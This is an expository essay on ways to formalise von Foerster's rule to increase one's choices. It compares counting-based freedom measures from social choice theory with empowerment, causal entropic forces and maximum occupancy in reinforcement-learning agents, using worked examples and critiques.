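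Pattanaik and Xu later tried sorting options into groups of similar ones and counting the groups. Van Hees objects that this still ignores how dissimilar the options are. If a blue train, a red bus and a glass of red wine all count as dissimilar, then by this measure a choice between the train and the bus offers as much freedom as a choice between the train and the wine.

Other economists have placed options in a space and measured how far apart they lie. Marlies Ahlert measures the region that the options span, and Eckehard Rosenbaum measures the distance between the two furthest apart. If opinions are placed on a scale from left to right, both measures give a country that permits only the two extremes as much freedom of speech as one that also permits everything in between, an odd result that Ahlert accepts.

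Van Hees tests a weaker form of independence that takes distance into account. If two sets rank equally and a new option is added to both, the set further from that option then ranks higher. If one set already ranks higher, it continues to do so as long as the new option is at least as far from it as from the other set. These conditions lead to a contradiction if distance to a set means distance to its nearest member.

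Suppose holidays in Greece can last one, two, three or four weeks. The first axiom gives {1} ~ {4}. The three-week holiday differs by two weeks from 1 and by one week from 4, so adding it to both sets gives {1, 3} ≻ {3, 4}. The two-week holiday differs by one week from the nearest member of each set, so adding it gives {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3, 4}. Adding the same two holidays in the opposite order reverses this ranking. The two-week holiday differs more from 4 than from 1, so adding it first gives {2, 4} ≻ {1, 2}. The three-week holiday then differs by one week from the nearest member of each set, so adding it gives {2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3}.

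Adding up the distances to all members avoids this contradiction but rewards near-duplicates. If someone can take a holiday of 7 or 21 days, a 14-day option adds 7 + 7 = 14 to the total, while a 6-day option adds 1 + 15 = 16. By this measure, a holiday one day shorter than an existing option adds more freedom than one halfway between the two.

Van Hees concludes only that measures of diversity that stay this close to the original axioms must fail. The philosopher Ian Carter has a more basic objection, since he denies that the diversity of a person's options affects how free the person is.

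Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, measure the diversity of a set by its members' attributes, an approach they developed partly for valuing biodiversity. Each attribute has a value, and the diversity of the set is the sum of the values of all the attributes that at least one member has. An attribute that several members share counts once.

Suppose that each kind of vehicle is worth 4 and each colour 1, and that the train is green. The train, the blue car and the red car are each worth 5 on their own. The train and the red car together are worth 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10, while the two cars together are worth only 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.

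In the paint-shop example, suppose each place is worth *p* and each shade *q*. Action A gives access to two places and three shades, worth 2*p* + 3*q*, and action B to four places and one shade, worth 4*p* + *q*. A scores higher only if a shade is worth more than a place (*q* > *p*). Few people would value a shade more, though a painter might. Plain counting is the special case of this measure in which each state's only attribute is being that particular state, and all these attributes have the same value.

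The formaliser must now list the features worth having and assign each a value. This is demanding, but other people can at least see the values and dispute them. The measure also assumes that a second option with the same attributes adds nothing. That seems wrong, because a second train with the same attributes helps a traveller who finds the first one full.

### Bad options

Sen objects to the theorem's first two axioms. Suppose I want to walk home from the office. In one situation my only option is to hop home on one leg, and in another my only option is to walk normally. The first axiom implies that I am equally free in both, which Sen finds absurd. He similarly objects to the second axiom because, if I can already walk, gaining the option to hop does not make me freer.

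Terrible options cause FSX more trouble than useless ones because there can be so many of them. A car that leaves the road can end up wrecked in hundreds of positions, and a plain count would include each as a state worth reaching. Programmers usually prevent this by pruning crashes and dead states, but to do so they have to make a value judgement, even if an easy one for a wreck, that such states are worth nothing.

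The obvious repair is to weight each option by its quality and add up the weights. This drops the first axiom, because walking now outweighs hopping, and the second for options with a weight of zero. Independence still holds, since adding an option adds the same weight to both sets. The two cars therefore remain a problem, because each is a good car and adds its full weight. Measures of distance have the opposite weakness. They would count hopping as a valuable addition because it is very unlike walking. A formaliser who accepts both objections needs both quality weights and a measure of distance, or attribute values chosen to meet both objections.

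Assigning a weight to every state effectively defines a reward function. At the extreme, a set of options is worth only as much as its best member. Economists often value sets this way, on the view that people care about options only for the sake of what they end up choosing. The "number" in von Foerster's rule would then be irrelevant, since losing every option except the best would not reduce the set's value. A compromise is to compare the best options in each set first, and count how many options are tied for best only if the sets' best options are equally good.

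Van Hees replies to Sen by distinguishing how much freedom a person has from how valuable that freedom is. He holds that preferences are relevant only to the value, which keeps them out of the measure. On this view, permission to hop increases my freedom, but the increase is worthless to me. That may well be right as an account of the word "freedom", but it doesn't make the count a good guide to action, because a person would have little reason to pursue increases that are worth nothing.

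### Whose preferences

Anyone who includes preferences in the measure has to specify whose. Sen seems to mean those of the person whose freedom is being measured. But he also points out that people adapt their preferences to their circumstances. A disabled person who has come to terms with being unable to get about may be content, and a measure based on contentment would miss what that person lacks.

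The political theorist Peter Jones and the economist Robert Sugden suggested judging options by the preferences that a reasonable person might have in the same position. They call an option significant if at least one such person would strictly prefer it to everything else in the set. Adding an option increases freedom if the option is significant and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A second car that differs only in colour therefore adds no freedom, provided that no reasonable person cares about the colour. Hopping adds none either, because no reasonable person would prefer it to the alternatives.

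However, Jones and Sugden showed that their two principles conflict with the first axiom. Suppose every reasonable person prefers a good apple to a rotten one. Adding the good apple to the rotten one increases freedom, so {good, rotten} ≻ {rotten}. Adding the rotten apple to the good one leaves freedom unchanged, so {good, rotten} ~ {good}. So {good} ≻ {rotten}, although neither set offers any choice.

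Sugden later argued that the principle about significant options is doubtful if freedom is valuable because choosing develops a person's faculties. Someone with three options, none clearly better than the others, may have to think hard. Adding a fourth that is obviously better than all three increases the number of options but leaves the person with less to think about. This matters for von Foerster's rule because his word "choices" can mean acts of choosing. People scarcely have to decide, in his sense, which apple to eat. Options over which reasonable people would differ are closer to what he had in mind in Paris.

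Pattanaik and Xu have worked with reasonable preferences too. One of their rules counts the options that at least one reasonable person would rank as best or joint best. It excludes the rotten apple but brings back the problem with the cars. If all reasonable people are indifferent to colour and some of them like cars best, the red car and the blue car are joint best, so both count.

Foster, who surveys this field in *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing*, has proposed a more cautious test. Set *A* offers at least as much freedom as set *B* if, by every preference on the list, the best option in *A* is at least as good as the best in *B*. This test needs no counting, but it often can't rank two sets, because one reasonable person may prefer the best option in *A* and another the best in *B*. An FSX agent has to move at every time step, so it would need a further rule for those cases.

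All these methods require the formaliser to decide which preferences are reasonable. That is less demanding than choosing a single ranking of outcomes, since reasonable preferences can conflict. The economist David Kreps took a related approach that does not depend on other people's tastes. A person may value a larger set of options simply because they are unsure what they will want later, so an option matters if it would be the best under one of their possible future preferences. Someone who might come to dislike driving has reason to keep the train available, but no likely change of taste would give them a use for a rotten apple. The formaliser still has to decide which changes of taste are likely.

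### Viable alternatives

Pangaro says von Foerster disliked the word "options" and wanted each alternative to be "a path to effective action in the context of our goals". Pangaro repeats the point in *Happy 105th Birthday Heinz*, where he says the alternatives have to be viable and appropriate for the current context. By this standard, a rotten apple does not count because it is not viable, and a third colour of car presumably does not count because it is an arbitrary variation.

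On this reading, the imperative requires filtering options before counting them, and the filter depends on goals. If the robot from the paint shop has to deliver a parcel to one of the places beyond the crossroads, action A gives it no viable alternatives. If it has to pass unnoticed at dusk, the three shades may be three real alternatives. The goal therefore determines which differences between states are worth recording, as well as which states are good.

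This fits poorly with FSX, whose proponents value it because the agent needs no particular goal. The two might still be partly reconciled, since "goals" is plural and goals change. Someone would have to specify a range of goals that the agent might plausibly come to have, and could then count the states that help with at least one of them, which is close to Kreps's idea.

This reading is uncertain. Pangaro bases it on a conversation in 1998, his later gloss is not independent evidence, and von Foerster's printed versions of the rule mention neither goals nor viability. But the reading fits Pangaro's other recollections of him. Von Foerster dismissed as meaningless the saying that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts, and rewrote it to compare the measure of the whole with the sum of the measures of the parts. For near-duplicates, the whole measures less than that sum, as with the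 two cars, which measured 6 together and 5 each. Pangaro adds that people are responsible for the measures they choose. The imperative would benefit from the same correction, because it is a rule to increase a number but does not specify what to count.

### Internal states

The states discussed so far have mostly been places, colours and vehicles, all outside the agent. Lowe (2020) asks whether the states to maximise should be internal, in *Maximization of Future Internal States?*, a commentary on the article by Hornischer and colleagues. The abstract presents FSX as an alternative to standard value-based approaches.

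What counts as one option can change what an agent does. Suppose the agent in the corridor has a battery that can be low, medium or high. Each move uses one level, and the agent cannot move when the battery is low. Square 1 has a charger, which raises the battery by one level for each step the agent stays there. Standing still anywhere else leaves the level unchanged. The horizon is two steps, and the agent starts with a medium charge.

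From square 1, where the charger is, the agent can reach all three battery levels but only two squares. From square 3 it can reach three squares but only two battery levels, medium and low. An agent that counts positions therefore has more options on square 3, and one that counts internal states has more on square 1.

Counting internal states is attractive because they seem closer to what matters to the agent, but a low battery counts exactly as much as a full one. A living thing that maximised the variety of its possible internal states would value being able to starve as well as being able to eat, so Sen's objection applies here too.

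Von Foerster might not have accepted a sharp division between internal and external states. If the brain computes its own colours and sounds, as he argued in Blacksburg, an agent can take into account only the differences that affect its own activity. A robot that cannot tell one grey from another would then have two options after the paint shop instead of six, even though an observer could see which shade it was.

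## Counting, information and entropy as measures of options

Plain counting works best when every action has a definite result. If results are uncertain, it counts a state that the agent will almost certainly reach the same as one that it has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching. The 2020 article also includes under the name FSX two methods that take probabilities into account, empowerment and causal entropic forces. The maximum occupancy principle, a closely related method, appeared later. All three use entropy, but in different and sometimes opposite ways.

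Entropy measures how uncertain it is which of several outcomes will occur. If the outcomes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, their entropy in bits is

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

Eight equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 3 bits, because three well-chosen yes-or-no questions identify the one that occurred. Two outcomes with probabilities of 99% and 1% have an entropy of only 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit if they were equally likely.

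### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. It is based on the theory of communication, in which the capacity of a channel is the most information that a sender can get through it. Here the sender is the agent acting now, and the receiver is the same agent some steps later. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, define the empowerment of an agent in state *s*, in slightly different notation, as

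*C*(*s*) = max *I*(*S′*; *A*), where *I*(*S′*; *A*) = *H*(*S′*) − *H*(*S′* | *A*)

*A* is the sequence of actions that the agent takes up to the horizon, and *S′* is the state it ends up in. *H*(*S′*) is the uncertainty about that final state for someone who doesn't know what the agent will do. *H*(*S′* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once they know the actions. The difference, called the mutual information, is the part of the variety in final states that the agent's actions control.

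The maximum is over all the ways of distributing probability among the action sequences. For example, an agent in the corner of the ten-by-ten board, looking one step ahead, has five actions but only three possible results, because staying put and bumping into either wall all leave it where it is. If it chose each action with equal probability, it would stay in the corner 60% of the time, and the mutual information would be 1.37 bits. If it made the three results equally likely, the mutual information would be log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. This is the highest possible value, so it is the agent's empowerment.

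As with counting, the agent uses the result only to rank its next actions, and takes the one it expects to leave it with the most empowerment.

According to Kiefer's *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025), *S′* in the original version is what the agent observes of the world, not the state of the world itself. The agent's sensors are therefore part of the measure, as they were for the simulated flocks.

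If every action has one certain result, *H*(*S′* | *A*) is zero and only the entropy of the final state remains. This entropy is highest when all the states the agent can end up in are equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of those states. The counts of 13, 9 and 6 for the middle, edge and corner of the board become 3.70, 3.17 and 2.58 bits. A larger number always has a larger logarithm, so an agent that maximises empowerment chooses the same moves as one that maximises the number of final states.

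Empowerment depends on where the agent is at the end of the horizon, whereas Charlesworth and Turner's procedure counts states anywhere along the way. On the board the two counts are equal only because the agent can stay put. Without that action, an agent in the middle of the board can still reach any of 13 cells within two steps, but only 9 of them in exactly two. In the middle of an edge the number is also 9, because an agent that moves into the wall stays where it is. An empowerment agent then has no reason to prefer the middle of the board to the middle of an edge, but an agent that counts states along the way still does.

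### Two rooms

When actions have random outcomes, the measures can rank two choices in opposite orders. Suppose an agent can enter one of two rooms, each with two buttons. In room 1, either button sends the agent at random to one of the same eight states. In room 2, each button reliably leads to a state of its own.

| | Reachable states | Entropy of the resulting state | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
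| Room 1 | 8 | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Room 2 | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

(The entropy for room 2 assumes that the agent presses each button half the time.)

In room 1 the uncertainty about the result is 3 bits whether or not we know which button the agent pressed, so the difference is zero. An agent that maximises the number of reachable states or the entropy of the resulting state therefore goes into room 1, while one that maximises empowerment goes into room 2.

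Empowerment also falls gradually as control gets worse. If each button in room 2 worked only 90% of the time and otherwise led to the other button's state, the count would still be 2 and the entropy still 1 bit, but empowerment would drop to 0.53 bits. If each button in room 1 instead led at random to one of four states of its own, empowerment would rise from 0 to 1 bit, because the agent could then choose which half of the eight states it ended up in, but not which state within that half.

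Of the two rooms, only Room 2 seems to me to offer a person a real choice, at least on von Foerster's terms.

In Blacksburg, von Foerster tied responsibility to deciding how one acts. Someone who presses a button in room 1 doesn't choose which of the eight possible states follows, and so can hardly be responsible for it.

But empowerment has a limitation too. The formula above assumes that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance, so it leaves out the agent's ability to observe and then respond. Suppose a coin toss determines whether the left button opens door A and the right button door B, or the reverse, and the agent can see the result before it presses. It can then open whichever door it wants. But if it had to choose a button before the toss, either button would open door A only half the time. The formula therefore gives an empowerment of zero before the toss, although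 the agent will have full control after it. Much of human choice consists of adapting to things that nobody could predict, including what other people do, so anyone formalising the imperative would want a version of empowerment that includes such responses.

### Causal entropic forces

A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules can be crumpled in far more ways than they can be straight. Physicists call this an entropic force. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, apply the same idea to the future, replacing the arrangements of a system at one moment with the whole paths it might take from its present state *x* up to a horizon *τ*. Written as a sum instead of their integral, the path entropy is

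*S*(*x*, *τ*) = −*k* Σ *P*(path | *x*) ln *P*(path | *x*)

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which only sets the units. The force is

*F* = *T* ∇*S*(*x*, *τ*)

The gradient ∇*S* gives the direction in which *S* rises most steeply and how steep the rise is, and *T* sets the strength of the force. The system therefore moves towards states with more varied possible futures.

This measure applies to paths rather than states. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), which applies the idea to groups of animals, treats all available future paths as equally likely, which makes path entropy the logarithm of their number. The ten-by-ten board has 25 different two-step paths from the middle, 17 from the middle of an edge and 11 from a corner, so counting paths ranks these positions in the same order as counting states. The order can differ elsewhere because several paths can lead to the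 same final state, as when three roads lead to one village.

Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems. In the simplest, the force pushed a particle in a box towards the centre. In the next, it acted on a cart with a pole hanging from it. The cart swung the pole up and kept it upright. Their explanation is that the cart can most easily move the pole to any other angle when the pole is upright.

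The other two systems imitate tests of animal intelligence. In the tool-use puzzle, a large disc represented an animal, and a small disc rested inside a tube too narrow for the large one to enter. The large disc knocked a second small disc into the tube, which freed the one inside. In the cooperation puzzle, two discs in separate compartments had to pull on both ends of a string at about the same time to bring an object within reach. Each moved under its own causal entropic force, and the two lined up and pulled together.

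Path entropy covers everything that moves in the system, not only the disc that the force acts on, which makes the results look less mysterious. Freeing a disc stuck in a tube adds many possible paths. Words such as "tool" and "cooperation" come from the comparison with chimpanzees and crows, since the object is of no use to the discs once they have it. Interesting behaviour appeared only when the force was strong enough and the horizon long enough. For the cart, the horizon had to exceed the time the pole would take to swing through a semicircle.

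Canessa (2013) disputed priority in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces*, pointing out that he had published the main relations about a decade earlier, for a simpler model. Kappen raised a more damaging objection, that the causal entropic force should be zero.

### Kappen's objection

Wissner-Gross and Freer state that the force vanishes if the system and its surroundings are deterministic, because the system then has only one possible path from any starting point and the entropy is always zero. In their simulations, random jolts, like those from a warm gas, make different paths possible. Kappen (2013) argues in *Comment* that even these jolts cannot produce the force if they are equally strong everywhere.

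He first notes that if the next state depends only on the present one, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps, averaged over where the system might be at each step. If the noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve), the entropy of a step depends only on the size of the noise. For motion in one dimension it is ½ ln(2π*ν*) + ½, where *ν* is the variance of the noise. If *ν* is the same in every state, the sum is the same for every starting point, so path entropy has no gradient and the force is zero.

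Suppose the noise is a coin toss that moves a particle one step left or right. After ten tosses there are 1,024 equally likely paths, or 10 bits of entropy, wherever the particle began. A wind that blows harder in some places than in others would change where each path goes, but there would still be 1,024 equally likely paths. The same is true of gravity acting on a pole. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) reaches the same result by a different method. If the size of the random fluctuations is the same in every state, it alone determines the entropy of paths.

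Kappen considers several ways around his argument. One is to shrink the time steps to zero, but path entropy then diverges. A modeller could replace it with relative entropy, which compares the system's paths with those of a reference system, but Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify a reference. Another is to let the walls absorb the particle. The force would then be real, but it would come entirely from the walls, and Kappen notes that the collisions in the original examples are elastic. A third is to assume that part of the system is hidden, in which case the first step of his argument fails. He allows that this might explain the tool-use and cooperation puzzles, but not the particle in the box or the pole.

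The objection doesn't apply to every use of path entropy. On the ten-by-ten board, bumping into a wall and staying put produce the same path, so an agent near a wall has fewer possible paths and lower path entropy. Kappen also doesn't deny that the simulated cart balanced its pole. But if he is right, the printed formula doesn't explain why it did, and the demonstration is poor evidence that maximising the variety of futures leads to intelligent behaviour.

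### Balancing a pole by control

Tiomkin and colleagues provide better evidence, because they balance a pole using a measure that does not count noise as variety. Their generalised empowerment is the most information that actions during one period can carry into the states during a later one. If the agent acts throughout and only the final state matters, this is ordinary empowerment. If the agent acts once and the whole later path matters, it is what they call a "kicked" version of causal entropic forcing. The measure excludes variety the agent cannot control, so it would be zero in room 1.

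For weak actions, Tiomkin and colleagues reduce the calculation to

*C* = max ½ Σ ln(1 + *ρᵢσᵢ*)

Each *ρᵢ* measures how strongly a small push now affects the later state in one direction, and *σᵢ* is the share of its limited effort that the agent puts into that direction. Empowerment is therefore highest where small actions have large effects. A pendulum hanging down returns to nearly the same place after a nudge, but one balanced upright falls left or right depending on a slight touch.

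They tested this on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it directly. The agent had no reward and looked only half a second ahead, but it swung the pendulum back and forth, building up enough energy to reach the top. This took about 13 seconds with ordinary empowerment and about 10 with the kicked version. The agent then held the pendulum upright with very small forces. Ordinary empowerment also balanced a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint, and a pole on a cart.

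The agent knew the equations of motion, so the experiment shows what empowerment can do with a correct world model, not how an agent might acquire one. The experiment also depended on a choice of how finely the agent could tell states apart, which Tiomkin and colleagues in effect made through the noise they had to add to its observation of the final state.

The result is in one way an odd interpretation of von Foerster's rule, because the position with the most empowerment is also the easiest to fall from. A person who followed the same principle would look for situations in which small decisions have large consequences, and many people would find that exhausting.

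### The maximum occupancy principle

Counting and empowerment both measure what an agent could do. Once the pendulum is upright, the agent mostly keeps it there, and the counting agent on the board may never move again. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents should instead make use of the variety open to them. Under their maximum occupancy principle, the agent chooses a policy, meaning a probability for each action in each state, that maximises

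*V*(*s*) = the expected sum over *t* of *γᵗ* [*α* *H*(*A* | *sₜ*) + *β* *H*(*S′* | *sₜ*, *aₜ*)]

*H*(*A* | *sₜ*) is the entropy of the agent's actions at time *t*, and *H*(*S′* | *sₜ*, *aₜ*) is the uncertainty about the next state once the agent has acted. The weights *α* and *β* set how much each entropy counts. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

With *α* = 1, *β* = 0 and *γ* = 0.9, an agent that will always have two actions available can get a value of 10 bits by choosing between them at random. With four actions, the value is 20 bits. A dead agent can only stay dead, so its value is zero. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues therefore say that the principle contains a survival instinct without any reward for surviving.

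They also prove that their measure is the only one that meets certain conditions. Suppose taking a path of probability *p* gives the agent an occupancy gain *C*(*p*). The gain must be larger for less likely paths and change smoothly with *p*. The expected gain from a whole path must also equal the sum of the expected gains from its parts. This additivity leads to entropy because two successive steps with probabilities *p* and *q* have a joint probability of *pq*, and a logarithm turns that product into a sum.

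Like Pattanaik and Xu's theorem about counting, this result is only as convincing as its conditions. The gain depends only on probability, so two equally likely paths count the same no matter how similar they are or how pleasant or terrible. The theorem also leaves the modeller to choose *α*, *β*, *γ* and the lists of actions and states.

In one simulation, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put an agent in an arena of four rooms, each with food in one corner. The agent used energy at every step and could move only while it had some left. With *β* set to zero, it visited the whole arena unless the food provided very little energy. When its energy ran low, it went to the food with almost no variation in its route. An agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time near one food source, and one that moved entirely at random died before seeing much of the arena.

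The agent's behaviour looks purposeful and lively, which may be closer to a life of choosing than standing still in the middle of a board. But the principle gives a poor result for the two rooms. Each room has two buttons, so the action entropy can be 1 bit in both. The uncertainty about the next state once the agent has acted is 3 bits in room 1 and zero in room 2. If everything that happens later is the same, the agent is indifferent when *β* is zero and prefers room 1 when *β* is positive. Maximum occupancy adds the term *H*(*S′* | *A*), which empowerment subtracts.

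Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested something similar by making one of the four rooms noisy, so that an agent inside it jumped to a random neighbouring cell whatever it did. A larger *β* made the room more attractive. Whether the agent sought or avoided the room depended on *γ*, because an agent that gives weight to later steps also needs to find food, which it cannot steer towards in the noisy room. This agent benefits from control only because it has to reach food to stay alive.

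Action entropy also counts actions that make no difference as full options. On the ten-by-ten board, the agent has five actions in every cell, including the corner, where three of them have the same effect. Action entropy is therefore the same in every cell, and the agent wanders at random. It would avoid the corner only if the modeller removed the useless moves. A panel of a hundred buttons connected to nothing would count as a hundred options, but these are surely not the viable alternatives that Pangaro says von Foerster had in mind.

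A small change to the formula can also remove the preference for more options. Many programs reward an agent for staying close to a default policy instead of for the entropy of its actions. If the default is to pick every action with equal probability, the best possible score is zero whether the agent has two actions or a hundred. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that such an agent has no reason to seek states with more available actions.

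### One name for several measures

These differences matter for the 2020 proposal. The commentary *The relationship of future state maximization and von Foerster's ethical imperative* criticizes the name FSX on the basis of how empowerment relates to the other principles that the article groups with it. It also uses the large body of empowerment research to support some of the article's claims and contradict others.

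The two rooms give a good reason to object to the name. Anyone who says that von Foerster's rule corresponds almost literally to FSX has to say which version they mean, since one version leads into room 1 and another into room 2. This matters little in a world without chance, where counting and empowerment mostly agree, but von Foerster's own examples of choice, in therapy and in politics, involve chance.

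Empowerment and maximum occupancy are still related. Kiefer treats both, along with active inference, as forms of constrained entropy maximisation, in which the agent seeks variety within some limit. For empowerment, the limit is control, so the agent seeks a wide range of observations only as far as its actions determine them. Kiefer connects this combination of variety and control with the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, according to which a controller needs enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it faces.

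In active inference, the agent picks actions that it expects will lead to the observations it prefers and reveal more about the state of the world. These preferences work much like a reward. If they are removed, the agent only seeks information, which Kiefer shows is closely related to empowerment.

The limit is harder to see in maximum occupancy. An agent that maximised only its immediate entropy would act at random and soon starve. A maximum occupancy agent also counts later steps, so it gives up some variety now to have more in future. Kiefer argues that this survival instinct comes from the way the modeller divides the system into actions and states. In the four-room arena, the modeller decided that an agent without energy has nothing left to do.

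## The world model and the time horizon

An agent counts its options in a model of the world. These measures therefore all require assumptions about which states exist, how actions lead from one state to another, and what everyone else will do in the meantime.

A lot depends on those assumptions. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes a simulated bicycle rider who maximises empowerment. The rider stayed upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions, without any reward for doing so. But the model treated a bicycle leaning more than 12 degrees as fallen, and nothing the rider did after a fall had any effect, so empowerment was then zero. If the model had allowed the rider to get up and choose between riding on and walking home, falling would have reduced empowerment much less.

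A false assumption can also leave an agent stuck. For example, the agent in the corridor of five squares might assume that it can go through a door at the far end to five more squares, when the door is actually locked. With a horizon of five steps, it expects to reach six squares from square 1 and ten from square 5, next to the door. It also expects to reach ten from the first square behind the door, so it expects to gain nothing by going through. If it breaks ties by staying put, it stops at square 5 and never tries the door, still expecting to be able to reach ten squares when it can reach only five.

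### What everyone else will do

Charlesworth and Turner's flocking agents assume that their neighbours will fly straight on. This is false, because the neighbours turn and change speed by the same rule as the agent. The assumption works because the flock becomes so well aligned that it is a good guess.

Charlesworth and Turner checked whether the agents could use an assumption that matched the flock's actual behaviour. In one version, each agent assumed that the others would steer towards a certain degree of alignment. Charlesworth and Turner measured how aligned the simulated flock became and used that figure as the assumption for the next run. After a few rounds the assumed and actual figures agreed, whether the first guess was too high or too low. The same happened when agents assumed that the others would copy their neighbours' direction with some random error. In the first version, however,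 the flock broke into smaller groups if the agents assumed an alignment below about 0.9.

This checks averages, so an agent can be right about how aligned the flock will be but wrong about where each neighbour is going. Every member of the flock also follows the same rule, which helps, but nobody can assume that about other people. If 50 passengers see one free seat on a train, and each assumes the others will stay where they are, all 50 count the seat as an option even though only one of them can take it.

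### How far ahead to look

Even with a perfect world model, the time horizon still has to be chosen. On the ten-by-ten board, 36 cells tie for first place at a horizon of two steps. At nine steps, the four centre cells lead outright, with 99 reachable cells each, compared with 55 for a corner. At 17 steps, the agent can reach the whole board from any cell except a corner, from which it can reach every cell but the opposite corner. At 18 steps, it can reach all 100 cells from anywhere, so the measure gives it no reason to prefer one cell to another.

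In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) use the name "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" for the problem that beings who can do anything from anywhere see no structure in the world. Such beings have to act through figures with limited knowledge and power, as the gods did at Troy. Agents with very detailed sensors can also fail to see structure, as flocking agents do when they have too many sensors. Salge and colleagues conclude that empowerment gives useful guidance only to agents with limits, and that how to choose those limits is an open question.

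A horizon that is too short causes the opposite problem. Suppose someone is choosing between a job and a training course. The job leaves four end states within reach however far ahead the person looks. The course leaves only one for the first three steps, because the trainee has to keep attending, and nine from the fourth step onwards. A person following von Foerster's rule could therefore choose either, taking the job if they look three steps ahead and the course if they look four.

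A modeller can avoid the sharp cut-off by adding up the counts for every step with a discount factor *γ*, as in the maximum occupancy principle. The course then has the higher total when *γ* is above about 0.72 (the cube root of 3/8). But the modeller must now choose *γ*, which is no easier than choosing a horizon.

Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, varied a weight of this kind on grids divided by a wall with a door. With a short horizon, the places with the most empowerment included the middle of each room. With a long horizon, the doorway had the most, because an agent there can quickly reach either side. A door, or anything else that opens up new possibilities, affects the measure only if it lies within the horizon. Salge and colleagues describe the same effect with a box that an agent can push. The box raises empowerment nearby but makes no difference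 to an agent too far away to reach it in time.

### The cost of looking ahead

With five actions and a horizon of four, a flocking agent must examine 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 future positions before each move, which makes 39,000 for a flock of 50. A horizon of five raises the number for each agent to 3,905, and a horizon of ten raises it to more than 12 million. Charlesworth and Turner trained their neural network on ten million decisions, which may have required nearly eight billion predicted views.

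A program can sometimes find every state an agent could reach without trying every sequence of actions. On the ten-by-ten board, an agent has 3.8 trillion possible sequences of 18 actions, but each ends in one of 100 cells. A program that lists the cells reached so far, without storing the routes, needs at most 500 look-ups per step. This works when many routes lead to the same state and the result of every action is certain.

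When results are uncertain, a program that calculates empowerment generally has to compare whole sequences of actions. The method of Jung and colleagues takes time proportional to the square of the number of sequences, so with five actions, each extra step makes the calculation take 25 times as long. They saved time by holding each action for several simulation steps, which let the cyclist look twelve steps ahead with three decisions, but this leaves out anything that requires a quicker reaction. Exponential growth remains a practical limit on the horizon in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026).

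Sampling is the other way to save time. It can miss some states altogether, as Plakolb's walkers can, and it may give too little weight to states that few sequences reach. Jung and colleagues describe a state with two actions, one of which leads into a trap where the agent's actions have no effect. The agent has two real options, to enter the trap or to stay out. But nearly all of its 32 possible five-step sequences end in the trap. A measure that treats these sequences as equally likely gives the agent the equivalent of 1.14 options, while empowerment correctly gives it 2.

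A program can do better by choosing which action sequences to keep. Salge and colleagues describe a method that examines all the short sequences and extends only the few that add most to empowerment.

### Agents that learn the model

In the third experiment of the 2020 article on FSX, the agent started without a world model and learned one from random moves, which took roughly 2,500 samples. The ten-by-ten board has 500 combinations of a cell and an action. If an agent drew these evenly at random, 2,500 draws would leave only three or four untried.

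At an early stage of learning, looking three steps ahead worked better than looking five, probably because a longer horizon relies on more of the model. From the middle of the ten-by-ten board, a three-step count uses the results of 65 combinations of cell and action, and a five-step count uses 205. When the model is only half learned, the longer count therefore has about three times as many places where an error could affect it. So the best horizon depends partly on how much the agent knows, and a beginner may do better with a shorter one.

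An agent that learns from moves chosen to keep its options open, rather than from random ones, may not collect the experience it needs. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) showed this in *From Curiosity to Competence*, using a simulated world of solid floor, slippery ice and deadly lava. An agent that learned the effects of its actions while maximising empowerment over the next step never died, but never left its starting position. An agent rewarded for improving its predictions explored the most and often slid into the lava. An agent given the sum of the two rewards explored most of the world and kept away from the ice once it had recognised it.

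The empowerment agent's caution comes partly from how its model represents ignorance. In a place the agent has never visited, the model gives every action the same spread of possible results. The agent therefore expects to have no control there, and its estimate of empowerment is zero. In an earlier pendulum experiment, Jung and colleagues did the reverse, moving a prediction's score closer to the highest possible empowerment the less certain the prediction was. Their agent explored readily and had the pendulum upright after about 250 observed moves. Anyone formalising von Foerster's rule therefore has to decide whether an unknown place counts as having no options or as many as possible, and the rule gives no guidance.

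Mantiuk and colleagues repeated their test with DreamerV3, a program that learns from images which states to distinguish. When driven by empowerment alone, it explored the room where it started but not the rest of the world. In further tests in simpler worlds, it settled into what they call a "comfort zone" when events were predictable. It moved around much more when events were unpredictable, and then coped better with new surroundings than the agents driven by curiosity.

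Other motives may work better for learning a good model. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares 24 motives, including several based on curiosity, entropy and competence. On visual tasks that recombine familiar elements, the most useful models came from agents that sought novelty relative to both the current episode and their whole past.

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate empowerment without predicting each next state. Their agent learns a set of skills and estimates its empowerment in a state by how well a classifier can identify, from the results, which skill it used. They tested it in Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. With no reward from the game, the agent collected resources, made tools and, early in training, built shelters. It unlocked seven or eight of the game's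 22 achievements in each run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method of this kind. Training took a billion steps, compared with 2,500 samples in the grid experiment.

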